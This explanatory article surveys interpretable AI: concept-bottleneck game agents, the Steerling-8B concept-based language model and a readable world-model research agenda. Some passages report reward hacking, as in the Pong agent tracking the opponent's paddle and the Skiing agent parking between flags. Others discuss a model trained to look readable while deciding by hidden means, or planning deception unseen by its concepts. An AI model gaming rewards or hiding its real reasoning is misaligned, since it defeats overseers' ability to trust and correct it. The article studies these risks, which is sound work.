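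If the list of concepts is incomplete, designers can add a residual, a channel that carries information from the input to the output without passing through the concepts. This usually improves accuracy, but a person can no longer reliably control the output by changing concepts. Suppose a robot stops in a corridor because it has mistaken a shop-window dummy for a person. If the residual also carries information about the dummy's human shape, changing `person` to false may not get the robot moving. Even without a residual, a concept's value can carry more information than its name describes. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* examines this problem, which is called leakage.

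Interventions also work in agents. In DoorKey, a small grid world, an agent must fetch a key and open a door. Ye and colleagues show that changing only the concept for whether the door is open changes what the agent does next. They also corrupted the concepts in four environments, for example by changing each value at random with 20 per cent probability. Reward fell sharply, then recovered as a program, rather than a person, restored the true values one concept at a time. The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) calls studies with people the most pressing need in this area.

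### From objects to a decision tree

Bird attributes such as wing colour describe one thing at a time, but an agent usually needs to know how things stand in relation to each other. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore built agents with several bottlenecks in a row. Their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, choose an action in three steps:

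1. An object extractor lists the objects in the latest frames with their properties, including type, position, previous position, size and colour.
2. A fixed set of functions computes relations from this list, such as the horizontal distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree chooses the action by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the relations and properties.

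Decision trees are hard to train by trial and reward, so the researchers first trained a small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, to choose actions from the relations. An existing algorithm called VIPER then produced a tree that imitates the network, and the tree plays the game. In *Skiing*, for example, one path through the tree leads to "right" because the skier is more than 15 pixels horizontally from the left flag.

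People can guide a SCoBot by deleting objects, properties, relations or actions they think it doesn't need. They can also use the relations to write extra rewards. Delfosse and colleagues compared guided and unguided SCoBots with ordinary deep agents, which receive only images, on nine Atari video games. They trained each type of agent three times per game, from different random starting points, for 20 million frames. The table gives average scores, and higher is better in every game.

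| Game | Guided SCoBots | Unguided SCoBots | Deep agents | Deep agents, older game version | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,043 | 5,080 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 137 | 107 | 102 | 51 | 161 |
| Boxing | 69 | 97 | 90 | 99.5 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.9 | 32.8 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 2,777 | 790 | 13,297 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
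| Seaquest | 2,411 | 1,055 | 837 | 1,262 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −6,530 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −22,983 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 0.0 | 2.4 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents on all nine games. That is roughly right for this comparison, although guidance seems to have hurt performance in Boxing. But the deep agents were a weak baseline. On an older version of the games, which doesn't randomly repeat the player's last action, the same kind of agent scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, but these are far above anything the trees achieved. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which worked from images and had far more training, passed the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games. SCoBots show that a readable policy can match a modest deep agent, but it remains unclear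 how one would compare with the best deep agents.

The relations mattered mainly for the trees. Without them, the trees did worse on six games, while the neural networks did noticeably worse only on Seaquest. A network can compute distances from raw positions internally, where nobody can read them, but a tree cannot easily compute them.

### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball and scores when the other player misses. The unguided SCoBot won by 17 points on average, but when the researchers read its tree, they found that it chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

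This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a short delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and found a 99.6 per cent correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide. Training did not penalise the agent for using the paddle.

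To check, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to the level of random play, although the ball was still in view and an agent that tracked it should have been able to keep playing well. Importance maps, a post-hoc method that highlights the parts of an image that influence a network, had not revealed this weakness. For the deep agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested sensible play.

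The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects a SCoBot could use. The resulting agents scored 17.5 in the normal game and could also play against the invisible opponent. They won by returning steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach.

The SCoBots learned a bad strategy despite their readable tree, and they failed as badly as the deep agents until someone read the tree and saw a reason to hide the opponent. The repair was simple because the opponent was a separate item that could be deleted. In a deep agent, engineers would have had to change the images or the training games. Pong is an easy case for a reader, though, because it has only three moving objects and it is obvious which one should matter.

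### Kangaroo and rewards written in concepts

Deleting a concept doesn't help if the reward encourages the wrong behaviour. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. Punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch, getting respectable scores without ever finishing the level.

Delfosse and colleagues used the object positions to write a new reward in a few lines of code. It rewarded the agent for moving left on some floors, right on the others, and upwards everywhere. The guided SCoBots then completed the level in every evaluation. The tree made the problem easy to recognise, but the researchers solved it by changing the reward, which required them to know what the game was about.

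A reward built from readable concepts can also go wrong, as happened in the game Skiing. The game gives a large bonus for passing between pairs of flags, but only at the end of a run, so agents struggle to connect the bonus with their earlier actions. The researchers added a reward based on the distances to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. It skied down the slope only after they added a reward for speed, and its score then came fairly close to the human score.

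These experiments tested action much more than perception. The OCAtari tool read the objects' positions almost perfectly from the game's memory, so the agents never had to find a ball in an image. In a separate test, the researchers hid each object 5 per cent of the time and shifted positions by a few pixels. The neural-network version of the agents coped in every game except Kangaroo. Real cameras can fail less randomly, for instance by missing every crouching patient.

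People also chose the relations, so the agent couldn't use one they hadn't thought of. The vocabulary of objects and distances doesn't cover mazes, so the researchers left games such as Ms. Pac-Man to future work. The same problem would arise in a hospital, where a robot can be two metres from a ward in a straight line and still need to go round three corners to reach it.

### Getting concepts without labelling everything by hand

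Outside a video game, somebody has to supply the true concept values for training. Earlier concept-based agents needed these labels for every state they visited, between 1 million and 15 million in the five environments that Ye and colleagues tried. Their method, LICORICE, needed between 300 and 5,000. It alternates between training the concept predictors and training the policy, because a better policy reaches situations that the old one never reached. To reduce labelling, it skips many near-identical frames and selects those on which several concept predictors disagree most. The resulting agents achieved nearly all the reward of an agent that received the true concept values, including in Pong and Boxing, where they worked from images.

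Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, do the labelling. The agents then earned 83 and 88 per cent of the maximum reward in two simple grid worlds, but less than 25 per cent in the other three environments, where concepts included exact positions and speeds. More recent work gives better models easier labelling tasks. In *ConceptTree* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, a language model proposes the concepts for a task, and a vision-language model such as GPT-5.1 labels each one true or false in a given image. A smaller system learns from those labels.

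Automatic labels don't settle which concepts an agent needs. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, treat a concept as relevant if, without it, the agent would confuse situations that call for different actions. To the hospital robot, a cart in its path and a sheet of paper in its path look identical: `in_path` is true and `person` is false. It should stop for the cart but not for the paper, so it needs another concept. The selection method measures this kind of confusion by a number ε, the largest difference in the value of any action between two situations that the concepts can't tell apart. The expected loss of reward then has a limit:

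V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

V* is the expected reward from state s under the best policy, V_c is the expected reward under the best policy limited to the chosen concepts, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. The limit is very loose, at 20,000 times ε for a typical γ of 0.99. Its main use is in choosing what the algorithm should minimise.

Raman and colleagues let the algorithm choose a quarter of the available concepts in five simulated tasks. With perfect concept values, it beat simpler selection methods in four tasks, with a 44 per cent advantage in setting insulin doses, but did poorly in Pong. Good selection also made interventions more useful. After a program corrected half the concepts, the agent's reward was 87 per cent higher than with any other selection method in a grid world, but only 0.5 per cent higher in Boxing.

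Selecting concepts well could not make up for predicting them unreliably. Agents in Pong and the insulin task did not reach near-optimal reward even when their concept predictors were 95 per cent accurate. Raman and colleagues also prove that no selection method can guarantee good results if the errors occur in the worst possible places. For example, a `person` detector that is right in 99.9 per cent of frames is still dangerous if its errors occur in the frames where someone is lying on the floor.

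### Learning what a relation means

The SCoBots used relations that people had defined. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent learn the definitions, because the useful meaning of a phrase such as "left of" varies between games. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder helps only if the player is on the same floor. In Skiing, the player must be left of a flag that is still ahead.

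In this system, a small network takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and outputs a value from 0 to 1 for how true a relation such as "left of" is. A language model writes a general definition of the relation as a short program. Training rewards the network for success in the game and penalises it for departing from that definition, and the penalty can fade during training. Logical rules then use the learned relations, for example "go right if the player is left of a ladder".

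In a simplified version of Kangaroo without enemies, agents with learned relations scored 3,625, close to the 3,683 scored by agents with handwritten relations. Agents that used the language model's definition unchanged scored only 910. The learned relations improved as they moved away from that definition, but training for a higher score also moved them away from the general meaning of their names. In some runs, `left_of_ladder` wrongly became true because of a ladder on a different floor, and `on_ladder` was biased towards the top floor, probably because reaching it gave such a large reward.

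In the full games, which include enemies, agents with higher scores did not always do better at the game's main goal. In Kangaroo, the agents with learned relations scored higher than those with handwritten relations but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for the handwritten version. In Seaquest, where the goal is to rescue divers, the handwritten version scored highest but rescued no full group of divers, while an agent with learned relations rescued about one group per game.

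These full-game agents don't act only on named concepts, because they blend the logical rules with a neural policy that works directly from images. In Kangaroo, the neural policy takes over when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close. This makes sense for winning, since quick reactions are hard to write as rules, but it means nobody can read how the agent chooses its actions when it is in the most danger. A hospital robot built this way would plan its route with readable rules but use an unreadable network to react when a person steps out of a doorway.

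### Harder tasks and weaker bottlenecks

Researchers have also applied concept-based methods to team games, board games and robot arms, often by relaxing either the names or the bottleneck.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, train teams of agents on StarCraft battles in which each unit sees only part of the field. Each agent compresses what it has observed into a few concepts and uses them to estimate the value of its actions. The paper reports performance competitive with other methods. No one labels the concepts, which are trained so that a second network can rebuild the agent's observation from them. A person therefore has to work out afterwards what each concept stands for. Each concept is also a list of numbers rather than a single value that someone could set to true or false.

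*Prism* (2026) uses a similar approach for the board game Go and identifies concepts by number. Adding the bottleneck did not measurably reduce performance, and the agent won all its games against GnuGo, an older Go program. To find out which concepts mattered, the researchers made the agent play random moves whenever a particular concept was active. Doing this for concept 16, active in 15.4 per cent of positions, cut the win rate to 51.8 per cent. Doing it for the most common concept, active in 33 per cent of positions, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. How often a concept appears is therefore not a reliable guide to which concepts to check. The experiment is weak evidence about strong play, because a random player's win rate against the same opponent was close to 51.8 per cent.

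Robot researchers have used concepts to help train a policy without making its actions depend on them. In *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model picked out the objects relevant to a task, and the robot's policy learned to reconstruct them as a side task. The policy also earned extra reward based on how well it reconstructed them, which directed its exploration towards those objects. A real robot arm then succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts at a manipulation task. Because the robot does not act on the concepts directly, this approach tolerates errors in them, but correcting a concept would not change what the arm does.

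*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) presents ORBiT, an Atari agent that keeps readable inputs but replaces the readable tree with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The inputs describe each object by its type and by its position and velocity relative to one chosen object, usually the player. The researchers trained ORBiT on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames each, with five runs per game. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level, ORBiT scored 1.10, an agent that works from images scored 0.69, and the same transformer with ordinary screen coordinates scored 0.54.

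The change of coordinates also made the agent more robust. In games altered in ways it hadn't met in training, ORBiT lost 4 per cent of its score, while the version with screen coordinates lost 30 per cent. In simulated table football with all eight rods, ORBiT learned to play from scratch and conceded 73 goals out of 50,000 to the version with screen coordinates. A person still has to choose the reference object, and performance depends heavily on the choice. In a game of tag, the agent made 22.4 catches per round when positions were relative to the player, but 0.7 when they were relative to an irrelevant moving object.

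Like the SCoBots, ORBiT received almost perfect object positions from software, and Derstroff and colleagues have not yet tested it on a physical robot. Its transformer is also as hard to interpret as any other neural network. An engineer could remove an object from its input, as Delfosse and colleagues did in Pong, but would have no decision tree showing which one to remove.

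## Can a large language model be made to predict through named concepts?

Engineers can build a large language model that predicts partly through named concepts. Such a model computes the score of each possible next word as a sum in which named concepts have their own terms. The largest public attempt, Steerling-8B, also needs terms that nobody named in advance. The company Guide Labs released this 8-billion-parameter model in February 2026, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company built and tested it.

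The main difficulty is naming enough concepts. Ten are enough to grade a knee x-ray, but a language model has to be able to write about any subject. Earlier designs avoided this problem by narrowing the task or giving up on names. Chung-En Sun and colleagues (2025) used concepts for specific tasks, such as sorting news stories into world, sport, business and technology. John Hewitt and colleagues (2023) built "backpack" language models, which give each word several readable sense vectors instead of named concepts. Ismail and colleagues (2024) let a generative model learn extra, unnamed concepts alongside the named ones, and Steerling applies that idea on a much larger scale.

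### Building a vocabulary of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs built its vocabulary with a pipeline called Atlas, which works in three stages.

1. Software split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model from the company Mistral tagged each one. For example, a passage about a fishing trip in a Pokémon cartoon got tags for its topic ("anime"), its purpose ("storytelling"), its tone ("lighthearted") and minor details ("fishing techniques"). This produced about 14 million different tags.
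2. A clustering program grouped the tags by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" fell into the same group. The Mistral model rated how well each of the 80,000 groups held together, and the team discarded about 17,000. The model then gave each remaining group a name and a one-sentence description, and further rounds merged near-duplicates.
3. A smaller model learned to assign the resulting concepts to new text. It labelled the whole training collection, about 11 billion passages.

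The final list has 33,732 entries. Nearly all describe what a passage is about, and 38 per cent of them fall under science. About 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups, and only 8 concern categories the team considered relevant to alignment.

The labels are noisy. A language model rated how well the assigned concepts fitted passages that the labelling model had not seen, and the average rating was 2.94 on a scale from 1 (absent) through 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central). Steerling therefore learned from labels that were usually relevant but often described something minor in the passage. The labels also cover whole passages, so they don't identify which words express a concept.

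### Splitting a word's score into parts

Steerling is a diffusion language model. Instead of writing strictly from left to right, it starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in, usually beginning with those it is most confident about. For each blank, a network of 32 layers produces a hidden state, h, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would turn this list directly into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Steerling first passes it through a concept module, which splits it into three parts:

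h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the labelled concepts. Each has an activation between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly it is present, and a learned embedding, K. The module multiplies each embedding by its concept's activation and adds up the results. It computes the second part, û, the same way from 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no names when training begins. The finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts at a time. The residual, ε, is what remains of h.

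Each word y has its own list of weights, W_y. Its score is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in h and W_y, written h·W_y. This operation is linear, so the score splits in the same way as h:

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

Here kᵢ and uⱼ are the activations of the labelled and discovered concepts, and Uⱼ is the embedding of a discovered concept.

Suppose a hospital's language model is completing the notice "Corridor 3 is closed for ___", and its hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 2). The labelled concept `building maintenance` has activation 0.9 and embedding (2, 1), so it contributes (1.8, 0.9). One discovered concept has activation 0.5 and embedding (1, 1), so it contributes (0.5, 0.5). That leaves (0.7, 0.6) for the residual. The weights are (1, 2) for "cleaning" and (2, 0) for "repairs".

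| Part | Contribution to h | Score for "cleaning" | Score for "repairs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `building maintenance` | (1.8, 0.9) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Discovered concept | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Residual | (0.7, 0.6) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The model gives "cleaning" a higher score than "repairs". The labelled concept, `building maintenance`, contributes more than anything else to the score for "cleaning", but it contributes just as much to "repairs". The difference between the scores comes entirely from the discovered concept and the residual. If an engineer removed only `building maintenance`, both scores would fall by 3.6 and the model would still predict "cleaning". A list of the largest contributions to a word's score can therefore be correct without explaining why the model predicted that word over another.

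The exact split also doesn't show that the concepts are good. The module calculates the residual by subtraction, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, even if the concepts are meaningless. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, by contrast, Koh and colleagues predicted the output from the concepts alone. Barbiero (2026) diagrammed Steerling's operations in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* and concluded from the diagram that Steerling is a residual model. Whether its concepts contribute much to its predictions depends on how Guide Labs trained it.

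### Tying the concepts to their names

Training minimises four losses together. The main one measures how badly the model predicts the hidden words. The other three shape the concept module:

- The concept loss compares the labelled concepts' activations with the labels from Atlas. Since a label covers a whole passage, the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at one or more of the hidden words. If `building maintenance` has an activation of 0.5 at each of three hidden words, that probability is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.
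- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to match whatever part of the hidden state the correct labelled concepts leave over. If they matched it perfectly, the residual would be zero.
- The independence loss penalises the discovered concepts for duplicating information that the labelled ones already carry.

The training software also switched the residual off at random, 10 per cent of the time in the main run and 30 per cent later, to keep the model from depending on it too heavily.

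These losses don't prevent the main loss from pushing extra information into a labelled concept when that helps predict words. Guide Labs therefore replaced the model's activations with the Atlas labels before computing the output. It did this every time at first, then half the time, and phased it out in a second, shorter stage of training.

In an experiment with a smaller model, the team had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matched the words its embedding favoured most. The average rose to about 3.7 when the replacement continued half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when the team phased it out early. Both versions predicted text equally well, so developers who checked only the model's performance would not have noticed that the concepts in one version matched their names less well.

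Guide Labs also trained a small model without a residual. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text from four options, levelled off at about 31 per cent, compared with 36 per cent with the residual. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so removing the residual cut the model's gain over guessing by almost half. Guide Labs kept the residual, accepting the same trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that designers face with smaller concept bottlenecks.

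### How much the labelled concepts contribute

Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that over 84 per cent of the contribution to each word comes from the concept module. Madsen and colleagues give 85.1 per cent after the main training run, 87.6 per cent after the second stage and 89.3 per cent after further training to follow instructions. To get these figures, they add the sizes of the labelled and discovered parts of a word's score and divide by the total for all three parts. In the corridor example, the module's share of the score for "cleaning" is 73 per cent, while `building maintenance` accounts for 51 per cent.

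The published percentages combine labelled and discovered concepts, so they can't be used to work out how much of a prediction passes through names that Guide Labs chose beforehand. The discovered concepts seem to contribute a lot, since there are three times as many of them and they are trained to capture everything the labelled ones miss. In one small experiment, the team compressed only the embeddings of the discovered concepts, and the whole module's share fell from about 90 to about 80 per cent.

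People have to name the discovered concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes doing this by listing the words that a concept favours most and looking for a theme. One concept favours British spellings, another favours words for "you" in six languages, and others respond to typing errors or broken characters. On a measure of coherence calculated from the model's internal values, the scores of discovered concepts centred on 0.20 to 0.30 and those of labelled concepts on 0.35 to 0.45, though the two groups overlapped substantially. A language model rated the two groups about equally crisp and useful.

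These discovered concepts are interesting, but naming them is post-hoc interpretability. It is easier than usual because the model already separates its hidden state into individual concepts, each of which contributes to the output. Still, nobody chose their meanings in advance, and a theme among the words most strongly associated with a concept may not cover everything it does.

### Whether the cost grows with scale

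A readable design would be little use for advanced AI if its disadvantage grew as models got larger. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained four families of models, whose networks had about 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters. Two families generated text from left to right, as most language models do, and two used diffusion. One family of each type had the concept module and the other did not.

For each family of models, the team measured the lowest prediction loss achieved with a given amount of computing and fitted a curve to the results. Ten times the computing reduced the loss by about 11 per cent in diffusion models without concepts and 15 per cent in those with them. In left-to-right models, the reductions were 13 per cent without concepts and 15 per cent with them. The team concludes that the module adds a small overhead that stays fixed as computing increases.

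The experiments support part of this conclusion. They show no sign that the penalty for using concepts grows, but they don't establish that it is fixed. The curves imply that models with concepts catch up, which the team attributes partly to the module's constant size. The module makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest models and 4 per cent in Steerling, so it handicaps small models more than large ones.

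The comparison also covers a narrower range of computing than the three orders of magnitude the team describes. The matched families used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3.09 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², nearly 250 times the largest of these, and has no version without concepts for comparison. One curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, close to the actual 2.72. A simpler curve predicted 2.25, so extrapolating this far depends heavily on the choice of curve.

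Madsen and colleagues also report that larger training budgets made the models more interpretable on four measures: how accurately they detected labelled concepts, how little the labelled and discovered parts overlapped, the module's share of each prediction, and how well each concept's top words matched its name. That would be important because people usually expect larger models to be harder to understand. But the overlap in Steerling rose sharply in the last third of its main training run. The second stage of training reduced it, and training on instructions then raised it to its highest reported level. The match between words and names peaked near 4 out of 5 early in the main run and ended at 3.73.

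### How capable Steerling is

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary published alongside the paper, compares Steerling with six other models of about the same size. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and MATH has harder ones. The average covers seven benchmarks, including three not shown.

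| Model | Training compute (Steerling = 1) | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 8.0 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 6.0 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 31.4 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 19.1 | 67.3 |
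| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 24.3 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 16.0 | 60.0 |

Guide Labs summarises these results as within about 10 per cent of the other models on average, but that average includes two weak models that Steerling beats. The most informative comparison is with LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model and scored ten points higher than Steerling with only about twice as much computing. After both models were trained further to follow instructions, LLaDA averaged 54.7 per cent on another set of six benchmarks and Steerling averaged 33.6 per cent.

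The concept module may not be the main cause of this gap. Madsen and colleagues found that they had hidden too many words late in the main run, which lowered the model's MMLU score by about a quarter from its best, and that they had included too little mathematics and code. The second stage of training repaired much of the damage. Measuring how much of the remaining gap comes from the concepts would require an ordinary model trained on the same data and schedule.

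Steerling is a very weak model by the standards of late 2026. Its training took about a quarter as much computing as GPT-3's did in 2020. After its second stage of training, it solved 8.5 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, while the leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Madsen and colleagues think their results make a readable frontier model feasible, and they calculate that a module of the current size would take up less than 1 per cent of its parameters. But a model that does original research may well need more than 33,732 labelled concepts, and the team hopes to reach millions.

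### Steering the model by its concepts

To make Steerling write about a concept, its operators add the concept's embedding to the hidden state in the later layers, before the concept module. To suppress a concept, they subtract the embedding there and also lower the scores of words the concept makes more likely. They leave other words' scores unchanged, because simply subtracting a publishing concept, for example, also raised the scores of unrelated words such as "breakpoints".

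Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
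| Steering after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the writing was worse. After the main run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered toward them, because the model had not been steered during training. The team then added short phases that trained the model to respond to steering, which brought the combined score to about the same level as the earlier prompting result. Steering is still useful when a prompt isn't reliable, for example when a user tries to bypass the operator's instructions.

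Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that steering reduced the model's compliance with requests for harmful material, including instructions for weapons and encouragement of self-harm, from 80 per cent to 29 per cent. The company got a smaller improvement by training a different model, a version of LLaMA, on 10,000 corrected examples.

The method suppressed concepts that were active in harmful answers. It also copied the whole pattern of concept activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposed it on the model. Copying a refusal doesn't require anyone to understand the concepts involved, and it would make the model refuse harmless requests too if operators applied it to them. The test covered only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for a public service, which has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Compliance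 with 29 per cent of harmful requests would also be far too high for such a service.

### Could the model only look readable?

Soon after the release, a forum post with the same title as the announcement, *Steerling-8B*, objected to training the concepts to match labels. The post called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", safety researchers' name for training a model against the same signal that people rely on to inspect it. A model trained this way could learn to display the right concepts while making its decisions some other way.

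Steerling's design rules out the simplest version of this problem because its concepts, unlike the output of a separate explanation program, are terms in the sum that produces each word, and changing them changes the text. Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. The company's check of the words each concept promotes most provides some further evidence. On average, these words scored 3.73 out of 5 for how well they matched the concept's name, although nothing in the main training run directly rewarded such a match.

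These tests don't rule out subtler versions of the objection. Removing the residual leaves the discovered concepts in place, and they could carry whatever the labelled ones omit. The word test shows that a concept does roughly what its name suggests, but not that it does nothing else. Madsen and colleagues concede that a concept named "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender, and that their formula would still calculate its contribution correctly. The objection might become more serious in a future version, because the team suggests rewarding models for which concepts they use to decide, and such training would directly reward displaying the approved ones.

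Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells access to Steerling through Clarity, a product it launched in June 2026, and it designed and ran the scaling, benchmark and steering tests itself. Barbiero, who works at IBM Research, provides an outside analysis of the model's structure but not its behaviour, and Guide Labs thanks Barbiero for comments on its own paper. The company has released the model's weights, so other researchers can repeat the steering tests and look for hidden information in the labelled concepts.

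### An opaque network before the concepts

The hospital robot's symbols come before its decision, whereas Steerling's come at the very end. Steerling's 32-layer network first processes the request, retrieves facts and computes what to write, all in numbers that nobody can read. The concept module then splits the result into concepts. The step after the concepts, which corresponds to the robot's action part, is fully transparent, but almost all the processing happens before it.

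The concepts also don't carry the model's reasoning from one word to the next. The network writes the next block of text using the words so far and its own stored internal values, not a record of which concepts were active. Unlike a correction to a concept store, an engineer's correction to a concept at one word affects later words only if it changes the text.

Most of the labels describe topics, so they often can't explain a decision. If the model is asked how many beds a ward needs, a concept such as `hospital capacity planning` would probably be active whether the model was about to write 12 or 13. The network does the calculation that decides between them, and the difference may reach the output through discovered concepts or the residual. Similarly, if a more capable model planned to deceive its users, it would form the plan before the concept module, and the labels might show only the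 topic of the misleading text.

Madsen and colleagues limit their guarantee to specific questions, such as which words of the input affected an output and how much each concept contributed to it. They write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

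## Can a machine write its model of the world as readable code?

Language models can already write working programs that describe small worlds with fixed rules, such as board games and simple video games. In the best experiments, a planner that uses such a program plays about as well as one that uses the game's real code. Thane Ruthenis has a much larger goal, which is for a machine to produce a readable world-model that contains more science than people know. This model would contain the knowledge itself, unlike Steerling's concepts, which describe only the output of an opaque network. Ruthenis wants people to use the model directly, while Byrnes wants a readable model to help interpret other systems.

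### Why a readable world-model might be enough

Ruthenis gave the motive in an earlier essay, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*. Ruthenis argues that engineers could make an AI safe if they could read and edit what it knows about the world, even if they couldn't do the same for its goals or plans, because the goals people care about refer to things a machine can't sense directly. A hospital robot might learn to seek high ratings on a tablet, since those are easy to measure. If engineers could find the concept of patient comfort in its world-model, they could train it to seek that instead. They could also discard everything except the world-model and train a new policy on it, or write their own program to search it for good plans.

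A search program written by people would be safer than retraining the robot, because the program's goal would be in the code. Retraining wouldn't prove that the robot had adopted the new goal, since its goals would still be hidden.

Ruthenis expects capable AI systems to keep their knowledge in one place and in one format. An AI that plays chess while arguing with its opponent has to connect the two activities, because an upset opponent may play worse. A planner that combines facts from any subject needs them in a common format, and researchers who deciphered that format could read all of the planner's knowledge. Early evidence suggested that language models don't store knowledge this way. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about the tower reflected the change, but its answers about Rome didn't mention the tower. Ruthenis thinks such models may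 be too weak to need a unified world-model, or may have one that researchers haven't found yet.

In *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis proposes using an automatic process to write a world-model from scratch, with no agent attached to it, instead of deciphering networks. People would then search the world-model for knowledge that could protect them from dangerous AI, such as a complete method for understanding neural networks. Ruthenis expects reading it to be hard, like learning a vast codebase and a new field of physics together, but not to require any philosophical breakthrough.

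### From layers in the world to short programs

The case for this plan has four steps:

1. People understand complicated things in parts. Nobody can hold a whole hospital in mind, but a manager can learn how each ward works and then how the wards depend on each other. The manager can also reason downwards, from a flu epidemic to the number of beds one ward will need, without modelling every other ward.
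2. This works because the world itself has layers. Once a nurse knows that the power has failed in the east wing, seeing one dark monitor there says little more about the next. The power cut is the information that all the monitors share. Ruthenis takes this idea from research on the natural abstractions hypothesis.
3. The shortest complete description of the data would have the same layers. It would record the power cut once instead of repeating it for 40 monitors.
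4. If researchers measure length in a language they can read, such as Python, the shortest description should be readable too. A program can also contain a neural network, but each of the network's parameters then adds to the length.

The third step uses a principle from statistics called minimum description length. The best model is the one that minimises

L(model) + L(data given model)

L(model) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and L(data given model) is the number needed to record what the model fails to predict.

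Suppose a sensor in the hospital's medicine fridge takes 1,000 readings of 16 bits each, so a table of them takes 16,000 bits. The temperature rises and falls regularly as the cooling switches on and off, so a program of 400 bits, or about 50 characters, can predict each reading closely. Correcting its predictions takes another 2 bits per reading, which makes the total 400 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,400 bits, 85 per cent less than the table. A reader can also see the length of the cooling cycle in the program, but would have to work it out from the table.

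Needless detail also increases this sum. A 3,000-bit program that needed only half a bit of correction per reading would total 3,500 bits, more than the simpler program. With only ten readings, the table would be shorter than either program, because it would take 160 bits and the simpler program would take 420. Scientist AI weights theories in a closely related way, with each extra bit in a theory lowering its prior.

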